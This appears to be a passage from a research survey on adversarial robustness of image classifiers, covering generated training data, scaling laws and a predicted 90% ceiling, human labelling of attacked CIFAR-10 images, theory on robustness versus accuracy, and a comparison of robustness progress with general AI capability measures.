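| Augmentation, with 1 million images | Cropping and flipping | CutMix | 63.35% to 62.81% | −0.54 |
| Network, with 1 million images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.35% to 65.54% | +2.19 |

The first million generated images helped far more than the next 49 million. Wang and colleagues think the network was too small to use all 50 million. Each epoch covers 50,000 images regardless of the pool's size, so a larger pool adds no training time and only reduces how often the network sees the same image. Longer training also helped when generated images were used, but had led to overfitting without them.

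The quality of generated training images can matter more than their number. Training on one million images with an FID of 35.54 (lower is better) gave 57.78% robust accuracy, while training on 100,000 higher-quality images gave 58.85%. Above a certain quality, further improvement helped less, and lowering the FID from 2.48 to 1.82 added only 0.54 points in this short training run.

The newer generator made a bigger difference with a larger network and longer training. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 on 100 million images from the older generator and scored 66.11% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues trained the same design for the same number of epochs on 50 million images from the newer generator and reached 70.69%. In the same year, Peng and colleagues raised the score to 71.07% with a modified network design and the same number of generated images.

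On CIFAR-100, the same method reached 42.67%. The best earlier result with generated images was 34.64%, and a WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra images had scored 30.03%.

In addition to using images generated by a diffusion model, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained classifiers to match the model's internal representations. Matching these representations consistently improved adversarial training across the settings and datasets it tested.

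### Larger networks and the cost of training

From 2018 to 2024, the record-holding models grew from 46 million parameters to roughly 365 million. The second figure is an estimate for the WideResNet-94-16, extrapolated from the sizes Bartoldson and colleagues give for the 70-layer and 82-layer versions (267 and 316 million). The number of generated training images grew from 1 million in early 2021 to 300 million in 2024, or 6,000 for every original image.

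Size alone has given modest gains. Going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 multiplies the parameters by about seven.

| Training images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (Rebuffi and colleagues' baseline) | 54.44% | 57.17% | 2.73 |
| With extra real images (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.11 |
| With 1 million generated images (Wang and colleagues) | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.19 |

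In 2020, Gowal and colleagues set a record 6.34 points above Carmon and colleagues' score (second row). They gained 3.23 points by changing the training recipe, for example by adding weight averaging, while keeping the WideResNet-28-10 design. They gained the other 3.11 points by using a larger network.

A large network also needs enough training to benefit from its size. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the 267-million-parameter network behind the 70.69% result was too big for the computation used to train it. With about the same computation, they trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59%.

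Computation is a serious constraint because adversarial training costs much more than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the cost in forward passes, where one pass means running the network once on an image. Computing the gradient for all the network's parameters costs about two passes, so an ordinary training step costs three. A TRADES step with a ten-step attack costs 27:

- Ten attack steps cost two passes each, or 20 in total. The gradient here costs only one pass because the attacker needs it for the image and not for the parameters.
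- One pass on the unaltered image gives the probabilities that the attack tries to move.
- Computing the TRADES loss takes two more passes, one on each version of the image.
- The final gradient covers both versions, so it costs four passes instead of two.

The total is nine times the compute of an ordinary step. By the same count, Mądry and colleagues' seven-step attack with a plain loss takes 17 passes, almost six times as many as an ordinary step.

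Bartoldson and colleagues found that a training run took about 7,822 arithmetic operations per parameter per image processed. For a network with 365 million parameters that processed 500 million images, this comes to about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, which agrees with the paper's figure of more than 10²¹. For Wang and colleagues' best network, which processed 100 million images, it comes to about 2.1 × 10²⁰. The 2024 record therefore took about seven times as much computation as that network and scored 3.02 points higher.

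### Training data and robustness beyond adversarial training

The evidence so far concerns networks trained against attacks on small images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether ordinary image models become more robust with more training data, using 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images.

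Unlike AutoAttack, their attacks used no knowledge of the model, no gradients and no perturbation budget. The six categories were random colour changes, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, objects moved onto new backgrounds, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic versions of the objects. The score was the attack success rate, the share of a model's correctly classified images that it got wrong after they were altered.

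On average, models with ten times as much training data had a success rate about 3.16 points lower, and models with ten times as many parameters had a rate 13.39 points lower. But large models usually learn from large datasets, and the correlation between the two in this sample was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of a tenfold increase in data fell to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size barely changed, at 12.53. The exact split is uncertain with 36 models and correlated factors, but most of the apparent effect of data seems to have come from model size.

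The choice of training images mattered as well as their number. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. Two SigLIP models were nearly as robust but were trained on about 155 times as many images.

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared four CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions. The models had the same architecture but different training sets. Attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time against the best model, which was trained on 2 billion images from two collections, and 24.3% of the time against another trained on 2.5 billion images.

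Data selection can also reduce robustness. A CLIP model trained on a heavily filtered set of 2 billion images handled colour changes well, but the strongest circle pattern fooled it on 87.7% of images, against 69.8% for the best of the four. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

These results do not predict robust accuracy on RobustBench. A model can ignore an overlaid pattern and still fail completely against a gradient attack. Zimmerli and colleagues recommend testing whether the trends hold for such attacks in future work. The models also differed in architecture and training objective, so even the comparisons of data quality are only partly controlled.

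### What a public table can separate

RobustBench records finished models and was never meant to be a controlled experiment. Its table has no columns for training length, batch size, computation or parameter count. The CIFAR-10 results that Wang and colleagues compared with their own used 110 to 2,000 training epochs and batches of 128 to 1,024 images, and they also differed in loss, network and number of images. When two entries differ in all of these, the gap between them cannot be credited to the newer paper's main idea. TRADES is the clearest case, with a gap of nine points on the leaderboard but one to three points under equal settings.

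Comparisons between entries from the same paper are more reliable because their developers usually changed fewer things. Even then, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the recipe. CutMix added 3.06 points without extra images but lowered the score by 0.54 points with a million generated ones. Both CutMix and extra images reduce robust overfitting, so using one leaves less overfitting for the other to reduce. Larger networks and longer training, by contrast, make extra images more useful.

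The 29.67-point rise does not divide neatly among data, compute and method, because their effects overlap. Better methods produced 14 points on Mądry and colleagues' design with no extra images, and the remaining 15.67 points also required more images, larger networks or more computation. But some of the 14 points, such as those from better augmentation, would mostly vanish if extra images were already in use. Counting the gain from extra images first would therefore give data a larger share and method a smaller one.

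Progress without extra images may also have been slow partly because researchers chose to work on other approaches. After 2020, only one RobustBench entry without extra images used a network as large as the WideResNet-70-16. It dates from 2022 and scored 57.61%. The groups with the most computation had moved on to generated images. Separating the causes would require training every combination of method, image set and network size to the same standard. Bartoldson and colleagues came closest, with more than 200 training runs across eight network sizes and seven sets of generated images, but they kept the training method fixed.

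## How high robust accuracy can go: scaling laws, human tests and theory

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out their 200-odd training runs to find out why CIFAR-10 was still unsolved. One possible reason was that networks and training sets were still too small. They measured how robustness changes with network size and with the number and quality of training images. When they extrapolated, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%. They estimated that people would also get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some attacks change what the picture appears to show.

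### A formula for the loss under attack

The eight networks were WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, and the training sets held 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million generated images. The images had seven quality levels, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54 (lower is better). For three of the levels, the largest training set had 30 million images. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the runs measure how much new images help.

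A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Language model developers use such formulas to decide how to split a computing budget. Bartoldson and colleagues took one of these and added image quality. With their fitted values it reads:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

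Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on the test images.

- The first term is the loss that a larger network removes. It falls from about 0.16 for the smallest network to 0.06 for the largest.
- The second term is the loss that more images remove. With the best generator it falls from about 0.22 at 5 million images to 0.11 at 100 million.
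- The third term is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. It is 0.56 for the best generator and would be 0.48 for perfect images, with an FID of 0.

Poor images raise the floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

A separate fit converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. For an FID of 1.65, the three loss terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The network, which was not among the runs used to fit the formula, scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack usually gives a result about one point lower than this PGD attack, so the prediction was within a point or so.

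The fit also predicted the loss well for two held-out grades of images. It did badly on the worst grade, so the team developed a second formula that allows for overfitting to poor images. They left out small networks trained on large sets of good images because these underfit, but including them moved the floor only from 0.48 to 0.49.

### The plateau and its price

With perfect images and unlimited computation, the loss would fall no lower than 0.48, which converts to an accuracy of 89.8%. The table gives the formula's predicted accuracy for each computing budget, assuming the developer splits it optimally between network size and images.

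| Training operations | Images from the best generator | Perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Computation has steeply diminishing returns. Ten times as much removes about 24% of the loss above the floor, so halving that loss takes roughly 370 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. At that scale, 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years. Training the record network took more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate is about 700 million times higher. Under the fitted values, a run of that size would need a network with a few trillion parameters and tens of trillions of different images.

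The predictions have been accurate close to the data. Smaller networks and larger training sets, chosen using the formulas, beat Wang and colleagues' 70.69%. One model matched that score with 20% fewer operations, and another, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

The plateau is much less certain because it lies far outside the data. By the formula, none of the runs in the fit reached a loss below about 0.73, and both the floor and the conversion to accuracy depend on the fitted trends continuing down to 0.48. The second formula has a floor of 0.52, which converts to about 87%.

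Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which fits a power law to the lowest loss at each level of computation. The power law has no floor term, so it cannot predict a plateau. For one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, or about 88% accuracy, while the two formulas predict 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80% and 79%. The three methods give very similar answers about how to train networks at present budgets but differ much more on how far scaling could go.

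### What people see in the attacked images

A floor in the formula might be an artefact of the fit or a sign that some attacked images have no clear right answer. To find out, three members of the research group examined the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. They labelled every attacked image with one of the ten classes, marked their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

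The three people got about 64% of these 2,629 attacked images right on average, or roughly 1,675. They did not label the other 7,371 test images, on which the network had withstood the attack. The team assumed people would get all of those right and added the two numbers to get the published figure of 90.46%. GPT-4 got 44.12% of the same attacked images right, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

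The attack accounts for about 60% to 70% of the 9.54% human error. People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they also mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the unaltered images. The photographs are tiny, and the network misclassified 632 of the 10,000 before any attack.

The team also sorted the attacked images one by one, counting an image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid and made up 28% of the network's failures and 7.3% of the whole test set. The paper's statement that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label is based on the human error rate, which is higher than the 7.3% found here.

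About 39% of the invalid images are deceptive, meaning that most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One picture of a horse ended up looking like a dog. The rest are ambiguous, with no clear object. A ten-step attack of the kind used in training turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog, so adversarial training may sometimes teach a network the wrong label.

The study used many images but very few judges, all of them colleagues who already knew the dataset. GPT-4's votes also affected which images counted as valid, and in an early trial a different prompt improved its accuracy by about 5%. The team published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

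The more basic limit is that the attacks targeted the network, not the people. The 90.46% measures how often the right class was still visible in images designed to fool one model. An attacker who targeted people could probably make more than 727 test images invalid within the same budget. Attacks on a weaker network may invalidate fewer. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv and colleagues in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one.

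### The record against a lower ceiling

If a network can reach at most 90%, the record of 73.71% is about 82% of the attainable score. With the invalid images removed, the network scores 79.49% on the remaining 9,273, which is also about 82% of the 96.46% estimated for people.

| Year | Best known robust accuracy | Share of a 90% ceiling | Points below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 49% | 45.96 |
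| 2020 | 65.87% | 73% | 24.13 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 82% | 16.29 |

Past progress looks faster when measured against a 90% ceiling instead of 100%. Between 2018 and 2024, the distance to 90% halved about 1.5 times, compared with 1.09 times for the distance to 100%. But even against the 90% ceiling, progress slowed sharply after 2020, from 0.46 halvings a year to 0.14. The figures for the early years are rough, since nobody has counted how many images an attack on the 2018 network makes invalid.

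Even allowing for invalid images, the network failed on 1,902 images whose original class the judges could still recognise. These were 72% of its failures, so most of the gap to 100% comes from the network rather than the benchmark.

### Later evidence on the plateau

Nobody seems to have retested the plateau directly, which would take new scaling runs on other kinds of network or a larger panel of judges. Zimmerli and colleagues repeat the 90% figure only as background. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer reaches 74.97%, too far below the plateau to confirm or contradict it, but it shows that a different design can compete with WideResNets, the only family the scaling laws cover.

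The benchmark assumes that changes of 8/255 are harmless. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (January 2025) reports human trials in which people could tell that an image had been altered more than 80% of the time at that size. This undermines the common description of these changes as imperceptible, but it doesn't show that the labels no longer fit, because people can notice a change that is too small to make them misidentify the object.

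*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) makes the stronger claim that some attacks within the 8/255 limit, on a defence tested on CIFAR-100, change the class people perceive. It argues that a benchmark should not count such cases as model failures. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding, but the evidence is a preliminary demonstration, not a controlled study with human judges.

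The predicted computing requirements have also encouraged interest in other uses of computation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies whether models that process images and text resist attacks better when they spend more computation on each answer. It finds large gains in some cases, mostly with small models, and only when training had prepared the model to use the extra computation to enforce its instructions.

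### Why robust learning can need more data

The theoretical work on adversarial examples started from the question of how much data a learner needs to be robust. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. They asked whether 50,000 training images might be too few.

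To study this exactly, they invented a simple task with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. Each number tends to be slightly positive for one class and slightly negative for the other, but random Gaussian noise mostly hides this. The learner has to work out which class goes with which sign for each number.

Suppose there are 3,072 numbers, each lean has size 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The learner uses the numbers from one example of the first class as the weights of a linear model. For a new example of that class, the weighted sum averages about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 550, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake. An attacker who can change each number by 0.5 can shift the sum by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 3,900, which moves most examples to the wrong side of zero.

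The weights are vulnerable because they are so noisy. The noise cancels out in the total for an ordinary example, but an attacker can exploit every weight at once. If the learner averages nine examples, the noise in each weight falls by a factor of three, and the same attack shifts the total by only about 1,800, which is no longer enough to change the classifier's answer.

Schmidt and colleagues proved the general version. If the noise grows no faster than the fourth root of d, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy against an attacker who can change each number by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant, the expected robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is close to 50%, the same as guessing.

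For a fixed ε, the extra data needed grows with the square root of the number of input values, which is about 55 for a CIFAR image and 388 for a standard ImageNet image. These figures don't estimate how many times more photographs a developer needs, because the constants are unknown and photographs are not Gaussian. The theorem concerns how much data learning takes and doesn't limit robust accuracy, since a robust classifier exists in this task and can be found with enough examples.

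The amount of data needed for robustness depends heavily on how the data is distributed. In a second invented task, every number is either +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white digits in MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Adding a similar step to real networks greatly reduced the data they needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

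Schmidt and colleagues' experiments support the idea that, on real images too, robust accuracy needs more data than clean accuracy. As they increased the amount of training data from a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Later gains on CIFAR-10 from extra and generated images are consistent with this.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there is a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet any learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy. The fact that people see robustly therefore does not guarantee that a model can learn to do so from a dataset of ordinary size. But these tasks were built to be difficult, and the theorem does not show that classifying photographs resembles them. *The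 Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that in some theoretical settings, more data can even reduce a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, and Bunzel measured this gap across the whole leaderboard. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for at least one task, no classifier can avoid the trade-off, even with unlimited data.

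Their task also has two classes. The first number in each example matches the class 95% of the time. Many other numbers are each shifted towards the right class by a tiny amount η, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their average identifies the class more than 99% of the time if there are enough of them. An attacker who can change every number by 2η reverses all these shifts but hardly changes the first number, which is +1 or −1.

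A classifier that uses only the first number has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. To do better on clean data, a classifier must get some of the rare cases right in which the first number is misleading and the weak ones are correct. But the attack makes an ordinary example look exactly like one of those rare cases from the other class. A classifier that gets the rare cases right must therefore get the attacked examples wrong, and ordinary examples are 19 times as common as rare ones.

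The theorem makes this precise. If the first number is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p at 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The result requires an attack budget large enough to make one class's weak signals look like the other's. If the budget were much smaller than η, the conflict between clean and robust accuracy would mostly disappear.

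*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four standard datasets, including CIFAR-10, and found them much larger than the usual perturbation budgets. It then proved that whenever classes are separated in this way, some classifier is both accurate and robust. It argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore comes from current training methods, not from the data.

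Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the definition of robust error in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' definition requires a model to give the same probabilities everywhere within the budget around an image. Suppose the true probability that a picture shows a cat is 90%, and a small change lowers it to 60%. The definition penalizes a model that correctly answers 60% for the changed picture, so even a model that always gave the true probabilities would not be optimal.

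Pang and colleagues proposed an alternative to the usual robust error, called SCORE, which compares the model's answer for each altered picture with the true probabilities for that picture. A model that outputs the true probabilities has zero error under this definition, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Because nobody knows the true probabilities for altered pictures, they proved bounds that link SCORE to the usual robust error, provided that a true distance measure replaces the KL divergence. These bounds led them to train with squared error, which improved existing methods and put their models among the best on RobustBench at the time.

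SCORE does not refute Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged. In their task, judging by the data alone, the attacked example is more likely to belong to the other class, so under SCORE a classifier should switch its answer. RobustBench, like the theorem, always counts the original label as correct.

This dispute matters for CIFAR-10 in the 727 invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues identified, where a change within the budget removed or replaced what people saw. These cases resemble Tsipras and colleagues' task. They are compatible with the large distances between classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, because those distances are between photographs in the datasets. An image of a horse that an attacker has altered to look like a dog is still near the original image, even though no real photograph of a dog is.

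The same point qualifies Bartoldson and colleagues' claim that perfect robustness is impossible. If the test images of different classes are far enough apart, a classifier could in principle score 100% by giving every altered image the label of its original. It would have to label an altered photo of a horse "horse" even when people see a dog, and no known training method produces such a classifier without the test images. The 90% ceiling therefore applies to models that classify as people do and is not a mathematical limit on the benchmark score.

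None of the theorems gives a limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They prove that robust learning can need far more data and can conflict with accuracy, but only on tasks constructed for the proofs. For networks tested on real photographs, the limit comes from experiments, which show that an allowed change can hide the original class of a small share of test images.

### The failures that people do not share

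Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the larger group of images, those that people can still recognise but the best network cannot. For each class, they considered the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by changing random noise until the network was that confident, then measured how many independent directions the samples varied in.

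The images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. The network therefore confidently gives the label "cat" to a vast range of images that look like noise to people. This set is so large that it passes close to almost any picture, including pictures of dogs and airplanes.

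A simplified calculation supports the idea that larger sets lie closer. If the set is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) in the space of CIFAR images, the average squared distance from a random point to it falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of directions rises to the maximum. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still four times the longest change the 8/255 budget allows. The calculation therefore does not account for real attacks, which succeed at much shorter distances.

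Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 networks of varying robustness. As they had predicted, networks whose sets had fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy. Even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than real photographs, and samples from the sets began to resemble the intended class only for the few classes with the smallest sets. This is a correlation, so it does not establish that shrinking the sets would make a network robust.

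They also write that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. Most of Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images fit this claim, since the judges could still recognise 1,902 of them, but the 727 that the judges could not recognise contradict it.

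## Robustness and capability progress compared

People sometimes say that robustness has improved much more slowly than capabilities. Whether that is true depends on which capability is used for comparison. The closest comparison is with ordinary classifiers, which developers train without adversarial attacks, because robust and ordinary classifiers are evaluated on the same image benchmarks. A comparison with general measures of language models is broader and leads to a different conclusion.

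### What robust classifiers give up on ordinary images

Bunzel built *VanillaBench* for the first comparison. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each of the 186 defended models on RobustBench. The ordinary models' accuracies come from Papers with Code, a public collection of leaderboards, and from published results for each network design. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

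| Test | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Shortfall against the best ordinary model | Shortfall against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design | Shortfall of the ten most robust against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
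| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

Comparing similar designs comes closest to isolating how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, but the comparison is approximate. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for the exact design and used a related network instead. The substitute for the large WideResNet-70-16 scores 95.34%, below the 96.0% of the much smaller WideResNet-28-10, so the true reduction for WideResNet-70-16 models is probably larger. With exact matches only, the reduction is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

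On all four tests, the ten most robust models come closer than the average entry to the best ordinary model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs. On the main CIFAR-10 table, a hybrid that combines a robust network with an ordinary one has the smallest gap, 4.27 points, and keeps 68.06% accuracy under attack.

Bunzel also breaks the CIFAR-10 figures down by year. The table gives 93.57% as the best ordinary accuracy up to 2018, which is too low, because the same paper lists a WideResNet published in 2016 at 96.0%. *AutoAugment* (May 2018), which searched automatically for useful ways to alter training images, reported an accuracy of about 98.5%. *GPipe* (November 2018) reached 99.0% with a very large network first trained to classify ImageNet. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reached 98.67% and mentions only one higher claim, of 99%.

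The figure is probably low because the source list is incomplete. Bunzel notes that Hugging Face had trimmed the Papers with Code leaderboards, leaving only 20 to 22 ordinary entries for the CIFAR tests. The 2018 ImageNet figure, 80.62%, is also below the 84.4% that *GPipe* reports, but this affects no comparison because there is no robust ImageNet entry from that year.

The next table uses 99.0% for 2018. Its last column compares the best ordinary model with the network that held the robustness record.

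| Year | Mean clean accuracy of that year's robust models | Clean accuracy of the record holder | Best ordinary accuracy so far | Record holder's shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 87.14% | 99.0% | 11.86 |
| 2019 | 86.99% | 89.69% | 99.37% | 9.68 |
| 2020 | 84.56% | 91.10% | 99.50% | 8.40 |
| 2021 | 88.39% | 92.23% | 99.50% | 7.27 |
| 2022 | 87.50% | no new record | 99.50% | |
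| 2023 | 93.16% | 93.27% | 99.50% | 6.23 |
| 2024 | 91.42% | 93.68% | 99.50% | 5.82 |

The record holders halved their shortfall while becoming more robust. The average robust model's shortfall narrowed from 11.86 points in 2018 to 8.08 in 2024, using the corrected 2018 figure. With the uncorrected figure of 6.43 points, it would seem to have widened. On ImageNet, the average shortfall fell from about 25 points in 2019 to 13.65 in 2024.

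Accuracy and robustness have risen together in practice, despite the theoretical conflict between them. Larger networks and more training images have improved both. But no robust model on any of the four tests has matched the accuracy of the best ordinary model.

### Points, halvings and odds

From 2018 to 2024, the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by half a percentage point, while the best robust accuracy rose by 29.67 points. Robustness made far more progress by this measure, but only because ordinary classifiers had one point left to gain.

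Counting how many times the error has halved accounts for the 100% ceiling on accuracy. Ordinary models went from about 100 mistakes on the 10,000 test images to 50, which is one halving. The robust record went from 5,596 failures to 2,629, which is 1.09 halvings, so the two improved at about the same rate. Starting from Bunzel's incorrect figure of 93.57% would have given ordinary models 3.7 halvings and made progress on robustness look more than three times slower.

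A third way to compare progress is by odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The best ordinary model's odds doubled, from 99 in 2018 to 199 in 2024. The robust record's odds grew by a factor of about 3.6, from 0.79 to 2.80.

The other two datasets give different results when progress is measured in halvings, as the table shows. The ordinary CIFAR-100 series starts with *GPipe* in 2018, a year before the first robust entry.

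| Test | Best ordinary accuracy | Gain in points | Halvings of error | Best robust accuracy | Gain in points | Halvings of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2018 to 2024 | 99.0% to 99.50% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 44.04% to 73.71% | 29.67 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, 2018 or 2019 to 2023 | 91.3% to 96.08% | 4.78 | 1.15 | 28.42% to 42.66% | 14.24 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, 2019 to 2023 | 87.54% to 91.00% | 3.46 | 0.47 | 29.22% to 59.68% | 30.46 | 0.81 |

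Robust accuracy gained more percentage points than ordinary accuracy on the same images in every test. Measured by how many times the error rate halved, its progress was level with that of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, clearly ahead on ImageNet and far behind on CIFAR-100. The claim that robustness lagged therefore depends on using CIFAR-100 or an earlier starting date.

The comparison depends on the starting date. Error on CIFAR-10 halved three times in four years, from 4.0% for the 2016 WideResNet to 0.5% for the best ordinary model of 2020. Robust error has never fallen that fast. In its fastest period, from 2018 to 2020, it fell by 0.71 halvings. Ordinary image classification had made most of its progress by the time the robustness record began. Some of its speed came from outside data, since the 2016 network trained on CIFAR-10 alone and the *GPipe* network was pretrained on ImageNet.

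Halvings of an error rate this close to zero are also fragile, because a drop from 100 mistakes to 50 could easily be due partly to the particular 10,000 photographs in the test set. *AutoAugment* tested its best network on a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 images and found an error of 4.4%, about three times the figure on the original test set.

### General measures of capability

People who say capabilities are advancing quickly usually mean general-purpose AI systems rather than performance on CIFAR-10. Three measures of those systems extend into 2026.

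Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, scores 126.19, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.48. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), so these figures are already slightly out of date.

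Index points cannot be converted into points of robust accuracy, and the two series barely overlap, because the index starts in 2023 and the leaderboard's last entries date from 2024. The index rose by about 16 points between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, while the CIFAR-10 robustness record rose by 2.64 points from 2023 to 2024. Most of the capability gains came after the leaderboard stopped receiving entries.

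METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in units of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model would complete with 50% probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. To estimate this, METR gives the model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length where the curve crosses 50%.

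A blog review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and nearly two hours for o3 (April 2025), with a doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. The increase from two seconds to 16 hours is almost 15 doublings in about seven years, while robust error on CIFAR-10 halved about once in six years.

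These horizon figures are uncertain. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. It also reports that modelling choices affect the results more as fewer tasks remain that models cannot do. The January 2026 update covered only 14 of the 33 models with earlier estimates. These problems are too small to reduce 15 doublings to one.

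Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, are closest in form to robustness scores because they are percentages on a fixed test. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Between those dates, The Decoder reported scores below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5 in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

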